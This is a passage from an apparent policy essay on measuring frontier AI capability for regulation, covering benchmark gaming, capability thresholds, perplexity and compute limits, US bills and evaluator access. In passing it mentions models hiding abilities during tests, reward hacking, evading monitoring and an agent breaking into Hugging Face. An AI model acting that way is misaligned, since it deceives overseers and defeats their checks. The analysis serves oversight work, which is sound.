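The parts are most informative when their results differ. Suppose the trend series is flat, but the reserve score rises from 12% to 30% and an agent completes two kinds of open-world task that earlier models failed. Officials could then report that AI is improving in ways the old tests no longer register. If the trend series rises by ten points while the reserve score stays at 12% and the agents keep failing, developers have probably trained for the familiar tests. Neither pattern shows whether people get more done with the model, so officials would need an uplift study to measure that.

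### When to retire a test

The evaluator should decide in advance when to retire a test from its headline results. It could retire one when the top five models have scored near the maximum and been statistically indistinguishable for six months, when more than 10% of a random sample of tasks are faulty, or when models have copied answers. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them before anyone knows which company will benefit.

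A random sample of tasks is important because a targeted audit can miss faults. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of those faulty, while five software developers judged 249 faulty. Some faulty tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. The detailed review covered only the flagged tasks, so it could have missed faults in the other 445.

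OpenAI also had a reason to look for faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on that benchmark in an index by Artificial Analysis, and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The faults OpenAI found seem real, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. But if only developers decide which tests to examine, they may not examine the ones on which they score well.

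Replacing a test can make an unchanged model appear to improve. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. An evaluator can avoid this by running both tests on the same models for a while and publishing the results as separate series. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists versions 1.1 and 2.0 separately. Combining them into one series would make Claude Opus 5.5 appear to get nine points worse.

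A retired test still has uses. Evaluators can track how cheaply new models reach the old top score, or compare transcripts from it.

### Who pays, and how to limit training to the test

Companies with products to sell pay for some of the best tests, including FrontierCode. Philanthropy pays for others, such as the transcript study, which received funding from Coefficient Giving. At the prices in the example, writing the reserve set and running 12 open-world tasks would cost between $412,000 and $640,000 in the first year, not counting staff and the other model fees. A government could easily afford that. It could also charge every large developer a fixed fee and let the evaluator choose the tests. Developers that hired their own evaluators could pick lenient ones.

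Developers will also train their models for any successful test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on, and note that some evaluation software doubles as a training platform. Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent models from memorizing the answers, but an evaluator who runs the test on a developer's servers gives that developer the tasks. The evaluator's contract with the developer should forbid keeping the tasks or training on them.

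The evaluator should also limit how often a developer can take the test. Lu and colleagues keep FrontierCode's tasks private but offer the evaluation to all model developers. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a test with a standard error of three points and advertises the best result. Chance alone would raise that result by about 5.6 points on average.

Training on similar work can be legitimate, because practice at writing acceptable code may make a model better at it. An evaluator can test whether it has by publishing half of its tasks and keeping the other half secret. If scores rise by 15 points on the public half and 14 on the secret half, the model has probably learned something general. If the secret half rises by only 3, most of the gain is specific to the published tasks.

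## Rules that depend on a measure of capability

A test result matters most to a developer when a law or company policy attaches duties to it. Suppose a law requires stronger security and a delayed release for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking exercises. A developer tests a new model, gets 42% and releases it. Three months later, outside researchers give the model a larger token budget and a scaffold that keeps better notes, and it completes 57%. The model was already capable of passing the threshold at release, but because the developer had measured 42%, the law did not require the stronger security or the delay.

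Those 15 missing points would be a modest error on a chart of progress, but under a threshold they exempt the model completely. A threshold also changes developers' incentives. They usually try to get high scores, but if a high score means a delay, they benefit from weak elicitation. They may be able to keep the score low without cheating, just by stopping at the usual token limit.

### Repairs for a score that reads low

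A safety margin puts the trigger below the level that officials worry about. With a margin of 15 points, the law would apply at 35% instead of 50% and would have covered the model that scored 42%. It would also cover a model that scores 36% and can't do any better. The right margin differs between tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, larger token budgets added nearly 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam but almost nothing on HealthBench. Officials also have to allow for the test's ceiling. A trigger at 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have been above the highest score a model could legitimately reach.

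Officials could instead use several indicators and act if any one of them reaches its trigger. Suppose they use the exercises, a contest against human hackers and a review of real attacks, and each has a 60% chance of catching a model that has crossed the threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But false alarms also become more common. If each indicator has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%. The errors may also not be independent. Three tests run in the same poor scaffold will tend to miss the same models, so the second and third add little.

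Retesting models at fixed intervals can catch abilities that appear after release. If officials retest every six months, a better scaffold released at a random time goes unnoticed for three months on average. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, twice as much progress happens in those three months, so officials should also retest after a major new scaffold or a large price cut. Retesting comes too late if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can keep a copy.

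If a test has saturated, or if the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, the law could presume that the model has crossed the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise. In the example, the developer would have had to report scores at increasing budgets, which would probably have revealed the problem. But a harmless model must be able to meet the standard, so the law should set the test conditions, such as three named scaffolds and $10,000 per exercise.

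A law can combine all four. The margin covers the gap that evaluators have already measured, using different kinds of indicators compensates for the faults of any one test, and retesting accounts for later discoveries. Shifting the burden is the most expensive option for developers, so it is best reserved for cases where tests no longer give useful results.

### How sure officials should be before acting

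Officials seldom know whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they need a rule for acting under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that it has, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the action is wasted if the model is below the threshold. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

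For the hacking exercises, suppose past retests suggest that the gap between a model's best performance and its measured score is normally distributed, with a mean of six points and a standard deviation of six points. Some models will then do worse than their scores, perhaps because they had memorized answers. A model that scores 42% needs at least eight more points to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is about 37%.

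| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Measured score that triggers action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 44% |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 36% |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 30% |

If officials considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad, they would let the model through, which turns out to be a mistake. If they considered a miss nine times as bad, they would act. The safety margin therefore depends on this judgment as well as on test data, and here the same data can justify a margin of 6, 14 or 20 points.

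The rule gives little guidance when a miss and a false alarm do extremely unequal harm. If a miss does 9,999 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act once the probability of danger reaches 0.01%. No practical set of tests can show that a risk is smaller than that, so officials would have to act on nearly every model, regardless of its score.

A better approach is to match the response to the probability. Say a miss costs 100 units. A second round of testing that costs one unit is worthwhile above a probability of about 1%, a six-week delay that costs 25 units above 20%, and a halt to all training that costs 300 units above 75%. At 37%, officials would retest the model and delay its release but let training continue. These thresholds assume that each response prevents the harm. A second test does so only if someone acts on the result, so its threshold should be somewhat higher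 than 1%.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Some thresholds apply to the speed of progress instead of a model's ability. Anthropic's safety policy has one for dramatic acceleration, which is met if the company either observes that AI has sped up progress enough or expects that it will.

A rule that relied on observation alone would take effect late, because measuring a rate takes time. Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index, and the pace doubles to 28 on January 1. At the end of June, the gain over the previous 12 months is 21 points, which looks like a speed-up of 1.5. The measured speed-up doesn't reach 2 until the end of December. If stronger security then takes six months to install, the company will have worked at double speed for 18 months without it.

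Measurement error adds to the delay. METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up included values well below and well above two, so if a rule took effect at an observed doubling, people could dispute whether it applied. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

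On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold applied without deciding whether Cotra was right about the present.

The weakness of this approach is that a developer can state whatever expectation suits it, such as slow progress to avoid a duty or fast progress to impress investors. To make expectations easier to check, a policy could require dated forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the pace of progress over the next six months will be at least double the previous pace. Outsiders could score these forecasts after a few years, and a developer whose forecasts always erred in the same direction would lose the benefit of the doubt.

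A policy can also use indicators that may change before the pace of AI progress does. Anthropic has published some, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Since August, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90% of it. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for that work went to safety. If the share of work led by Claude rose to 60% while safety's share of computing power stayed at 6%, that would be a reason to tighten safeguards even if the capability index had not yet moved.

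Other developers have set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the highest level for AI self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can bring a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second condition would be met very late, because at five times the old pace, three months of waiting for confirmation would allow 15 months' worth of progress. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 included a level for AI that has already made progress substantially faster than in the past. That level also depends on an observed speed-up, though Google planned early-warning tests to flag a model before it reached a critical level. Of the three developers' thresholds, Anthropic's most clearly allows for a measure that lags.

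### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a measure that doesn't depend on any benchmark. A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. To measure how well it has learned, the developer gives it text it hasn't seen and calculates

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability given to the correct token)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^loss, so a lower loss and a lower perplexity both mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%.

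Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A fall in loss can warn officials of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which is the measure's main advantage over tests for specific abilities such as hacking.

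Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. One possible milestone for better monitoring is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this proposal by calling for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

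Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

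| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

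Loss could also have stayed nearly flat for years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Officials who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that the measure leaves out such gains, that loss has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, and that nobody knows where the floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would be 38% of the remaining possible improvement if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.40. Near the floor, loss could barely fall further even if models kept improving, which is also the problem with a saturated benchmark.

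Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. To keep its reported loss above a limit, a developer could stop pretraining just before reaching the limit and do the rest of the work with reinforcement learning, or measure the loss on text that is harder to predict. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify them. Loss is difficult to compare between companies even if they all report it honestly, because they train on different data and split text into tokens differently.

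The shift to reinforcement learning could be harmful, since a badly designed reward can train a model to score well without doing the task. In Anthropic's recent system cards, automated misalignment scores fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. That would be a reason not to push developers towards smaller pretrained models, but the evidence is weak. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

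The two companies' positions are closer than their exchange makes them seem. Pachocki wanted perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants an index of fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. Even a simple combination of measures improves on loss alone, since a rule that applied at a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI and our ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

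### Computing power and money as triggers

Lawmakers often count the computation used in training instead of measuring ability. A developer can predict this number before training starts, and it doesn't depend on prompts or scaffolds. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later substantial modifications, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors.

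That threshold now misses many of the models it was meant to cover. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic might still have duties as a company, because the act also covers any developer that has trained one model above the threshold, but most of its models would not count as frontier models.

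Improving efficiency explains how this can happen. In an invented example, a certain level of ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2025, and better methods halve the requirement every year. By 2027 it takes 10²⁶, and by 2028 a developer can reach it with half the computation that would trigger the law. Officials could lower the threshold each year, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, which again requires a measure of ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early that frontier AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to better models, just as developers were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The computation used for that reasoning doesn't count as training.

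Spending is harder to reduce through clever methods, and the July bill uses it to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, said this would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. Spending works well for identifying large companies, but officials can't use it to tell which of a company's models is dangerous.

Revenue is the slowest of these triggers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and an operator offering it to others made at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, and an internal model may never have any. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken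 into the AI platform Hugging Face. That agent ran on an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would need different measurements, so a low measurement would have different effects under each.

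| Proposal | Main power | What officials would have to measure | If the measure reads low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Stop dangerous development, with no binding federal safety standards | How close a company is to causing a catastrophe | Audits look reassuring and officials have no grounds to act |
| MONITOR Act | Approve each advanced model before release | Whether a model is safe enough to release | A dangerous model gets approval |
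| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Block deployment and limit the growth of capabilities | How dangerous each model is, and how fast ability is growing | A dangerous model passes, and fast growth appears to be within the limit |

The FRONTIER Act is the most exposed to a measure of capability that lags behind practical gains. The July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could have used this power only after someone recognised the risk. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the proposal, mainly so that stronger state laws would survive.

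Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has a better default. Developers need approval before release, and officials can withhold it when the tests are inconclusive, which in practice puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a test that only looks conclusive can still mislead officials. In the hacking example, a regulator who trusted the 42% would have approved the model, and the approval would have made everyone else less careful with it. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model used inside the company.

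The SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three and the first to deal directly with AI that builds its successors.

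Growth is harder to measure than ability, because an error in either of two scores affects the result. Suppose the limit is 20 index points a year, a company's true rate is 28, and each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points. After three months the true gain is seven points, but the measurement has a margin of error of about 4.2. The annual rate could therefore be measured as anywhere from 11 to 45, so officials can't tell whether the company has broken the limit. After a year the range is 24 to 32, which is enough to show a violation, but by then the company is eight points over. If the index is also close to its ceiling, the measured rate will be too low and the limit may never apply.

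Limits on inputs such as computing power avoid this problem but miss gains in efficiency. CAISI would probably need both input limits and measures of capability. It would also need better data. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring roughly as much progress as 34 months did before October 2025. Thresholds written into the law now would be badly out of date by then, so Congress would do better to specify how CAISI should set and revise them.

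A waiting period depends less on measuring capability. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, but only for models that advance the frontier. Someone has to decide which models qualify, and a company could cite flat benchmark scores as evidence that its new model doesn't. A rule that covered every model above a certain development cost would be harder to avoid.

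### The case against early triggers

A rule that applies before anyone has proof of danger will sometimes stop a harmless model. If a developer releases eight harmless models a year under a rule with a 10% false alarm rate, and each false alarm delays a release by six weeks, the developer loses about five weeks a year. With the three independent indicators described above, the false alarm rate rises to 27% and the loss to 13 weeks. During the delays, users lose access to better models and the developer loses sales. President Trump has objected that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

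The most common argument about the downsides of restrictions concerns competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, so 13 weeks of lost development would be almost half of the American lead. But the article concludes that the real loss would be smaller, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American releases and would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. Delaying releases might therefore preserve the lead, while restricting development would give up part of it. Since a false alarm would do less harm if it delayed a release than if it halted training, the decision rule implies a lower trigger for delaying releases.

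Early triggers also give officials more discretion, because someone has to judge how likely the danger is. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator but has no checks on officials. He adds that the leading companies would shape the rules and shut out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a regulator who can stop any model that might be dangerous can favour one company over another, and the favouritism would be hard to prove.

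Anthropic's lobbying reflects some of this concern. A draft bill it pitched to Congress would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This limits abuse, but it could prevent justified action. If a model has a 5% chance of killing 5,000 people, the expected toll is 250 deaths, yet officials who took "imminent" to mean more likely than not would have to let the model through. Anthropic's internal threshold, by contrast, can apply on the basis of expected harm alone. A company can reasonably accept a lower standard of proof for restricting itself than for letting the state restrict it, but this gap is very wide.

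Early triggers can rest on claims nobody can check, which is the objection most relevant to unmeasured progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the company's six-week training delay happened, since only Anthropic saw the original date and decides when its safety work is good enough. A claim that a model is far more capable than its scores indicate would be just as hard to check. If regulators accepted such a claim without evidence, a leading developer could exaggerate the danger of its models and bring on rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

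Even an outright ban on the most advanced AI would require a measure of capability. The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced would prohibit "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. To apply that definition, a court would have to decide which tests count, and a developer could argue that its model isn't covered because it still fails some of them.

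These objections are strongest against expensive and open-ended responses. An unverified claim of hidden ability can justify a second test with a larger budget, since little is lost if the claim is false. To delay a release, officials should have to publish their estimate of the probability that the claim is true and the evidence for it, and the delay should expire after perhaps 60 days unless new tests support it. Except in an emergency, a long halt should require results that an independent evaluator has reproduced. Under these rules, the model that scored 42% would have been tested further, and the 57% result would have come before its release.

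## What developers should publish and who should check it

A score with a larger token budget would have revealed the capabilities of the model that scored 42% on the hacking exercises. Developers can usually supply such numbers because they choose the test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers advice on designing outside tests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what the company thinks reports should disclose: the system tested, its tools and scaffold, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

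Those items describe the test run. A reader also needs some facts about the benchmark, so a fuller list would be:

- Model: the exact version and reasoning setting, and whether customers can use it.
- Date: when the evaluator ran the test, and on which version of the benchmark.
- Scaffold: the tools and software around the model, and whether anyone built them for this test.
- Budget: the limit on tokens, money or time per task, and how much the model used.
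- Attempts: how many tries the model had, and whether the score counts the first, the best or the average.
- Tasks: how many the evaluator ran, which ones it left out and why, and how many it knows to be faulty.
- Human baseline: who the people were, what conditions they worked under and how well they did.
- Ceiling: the highest score a model could honestly reach.
- Other budgets: the score at, say, a tenth of the budget and at ten times the budget. Brown's cost plots would replace this item with a full curve.

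The scaffold item covers who built the software because a custom scaffold can make a score meaningless. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game with a scaffold written for that game and 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Human baselines also need explaining. On ARC-AGI-3, the baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players. The score for a level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline player gets 25%. Taking fewer actions than the baseline player earns no extra credit. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. A model that only matched the baseline player on every level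 would have scored 100%, slightly more than Astra's 99.9%.

### A launch claim rewritten

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, "at just 5% of the cost". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives several conditions behind the claim, which the table puts in the checklist's format.

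| Item | The claim in full |
| --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-6.2 Astra at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting |
| Date | Published November 17, 2026; test date not in the claim |
| Result | Astra 5.5 points higher, counting partial credit; the two scores themselves not in the claim |
| Tasks | 122 for Astra, 113 for Fable 5.2; the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model |
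| Cost | Astra's estimated cost per task about 5% of Fable 5.2's |
| Scaffold, token limit and attempts | Not in the claim |
| Faulty tasks and ceiling | Not in the claim |
| Human baseline | Not in the claim |
| Scores at other budgets | Not in the claim |

The nine excluded tasks could greatly affect the comparison. Suppose Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on its 113 tasks and Astra averaged 55.5% on all 122. If Fable 5.2 had earned full credit on the other nine, its average would have been 53.7% and Astra's lead only 1.8 points. If it had earned nothing on them, Astra's lead would have been 9.2 points. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by comparing both models on the same 113 tasks.

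The lead could also be due to chance. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the difference between the averages is about 7.7 points, which is larger than the lead. The real margin is probably smaller, because the models did mostly the same tasks and an analyst could compare them task by task.

The cost figure depends on the settings. Maximum settings are often poor value. If Fable 5.2 had scored almost as well at a setting that cost a fifth as much, Astra's cost would have been 25% of Fable's instead of 5%. But the claim may also understate what Astra can do, because "xhigh" isn't its highest setting. OpenAI quotes results for Astra at "max" on another benchmark.

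A fair version still fits in a launch post: "GPT-6.2 Astra at its xhigh setting beat Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting by 5.5 points, counting partial credit, at about a twentieth of the cost. Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks."

### Publishing questions and publishing procedures

Nothing in the checklist requires a developer or evaluator to publish test questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper from May, argue that publishing questions and publishing procedures have opposite effects on how informative a benchmark is. In their model, the power of a question to tell the best AI systems apart is

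φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model solves, or that none does, can't distinguish between models. The variable z, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it appears in training data. The benchmark's validity is the sum of this power over all the questions, weighted by each question's importance. The random error in a score is inversely proportional to validity.

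Suppose every question has a z of 0.1 while the test is secret, and publication raises it to 0.7. The last factor falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so validity falls by two thirds and the random error triples. A test that could reliably detect a five-point gap between two models while secret could reliably detect only gaps of 15 points or more once published. Memorized answers would also raise scores, a bias that is modeled separately.

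Publishing a benchmark's procedures, such as how experts wrote the questions and how the evaluator grades answers, lets outsiders judge the test without seeing the answers. But a developer could use the published procedures alone to train a model for the benchmark's format or scoring rule, which Esposito and Zhang include in their definition of z.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't find faulty questions they can't read. Engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading individual problems and tests. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of questions that the evaluator keeps renewing, with open procedures and independent governance. The evaluator could also publish every question it retires and let a few outside experts inspect a random sample of those still in use under a confidentiality agreement.

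### What current law requires

Three sets of rules already require some disclosure from the largest developers, though none requires the whole checklist.

| Rules | In force | Elicitation | Internal models | Changes after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | No standard | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | New report for a substantially modified model |
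| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027, in amended form | No standard | Much like California | Much like California |
| EU Code of Practice | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | State of the art | Partly | Updated report when abilities change materially |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them.

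The act sets no minimum standard for the tools, budget or attempts in a test. The developer in the hacking example could legally have reported 42%, as long as it hadn't promised a larger budget in its framework.

Developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of using models internally, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Developers can also commit to very little in a framework. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the duty to comply with the framework does little to constrain internal deployment.

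Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, and its own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. A better scaffold written by somebody else doesn't change the model, so the developer doesn't have to publish a new report. The compute threshold leaves a bigger gap. If Sam McCandlish counted operations the way the act does, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without any report under the act, though it publishes system cards anyway. The act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

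New York came closer to dealing with elicitation but later weakened its requirements. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to test whether a model would become more dangerous with more computing power or in combination with other software, and to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's approach. It gives developers less time to report safety incidents (72 hours, against 15 days in California) and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That office will publish annual reports, where it could at least point out missing test conditions.

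Of the three, the EU Code has the strongest provisions for cases where benchmark scores stay flat while practical abilities grow. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could manage, and to guard against models that hide their abilities during tests. They must update a model's report if its abilities change materially, and the Code's examples include gaining new tools and using more computing power when it runs. Signatories must also provide an update at least every six months for their most capable models. Under these terms, the developer in the hacking example should have found the 57% figure itself.

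The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. The Code also focuses on models that a company sells or intends to sell in the EU. It calls for some testing during development, but it may not cover a model used only within the company's research department. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's California framework and the public summary of its EU one, so a reader can check one document against both sets of rules.

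Signatories must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They warn that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists three weeks for METR's tests of GPT-5, two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days for SecureBio's biosecurity tests of GPT-5.5. Eight days of testing may produce an accurate score, but it leaves little time to try a second scaffold if the first works badly.

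### Evaluators inside the companies

Even when a checklist is complete, readers must trust that the developer filled it in correctly. In a January report on auditing, Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. In autumn 2026, the companies began giving some outside evaluators access.

Anthropic announced three tiers of access on October 15, as Reuters reported:

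- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some material, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- In the third tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

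Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic had broader redaction rights for the assessment in METR's November report, so the redactions in that report aren't a fair test of these terms.

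According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The access may be similar, but Anthropic can choose its inspectors and end the inspection, which a bank can't do.

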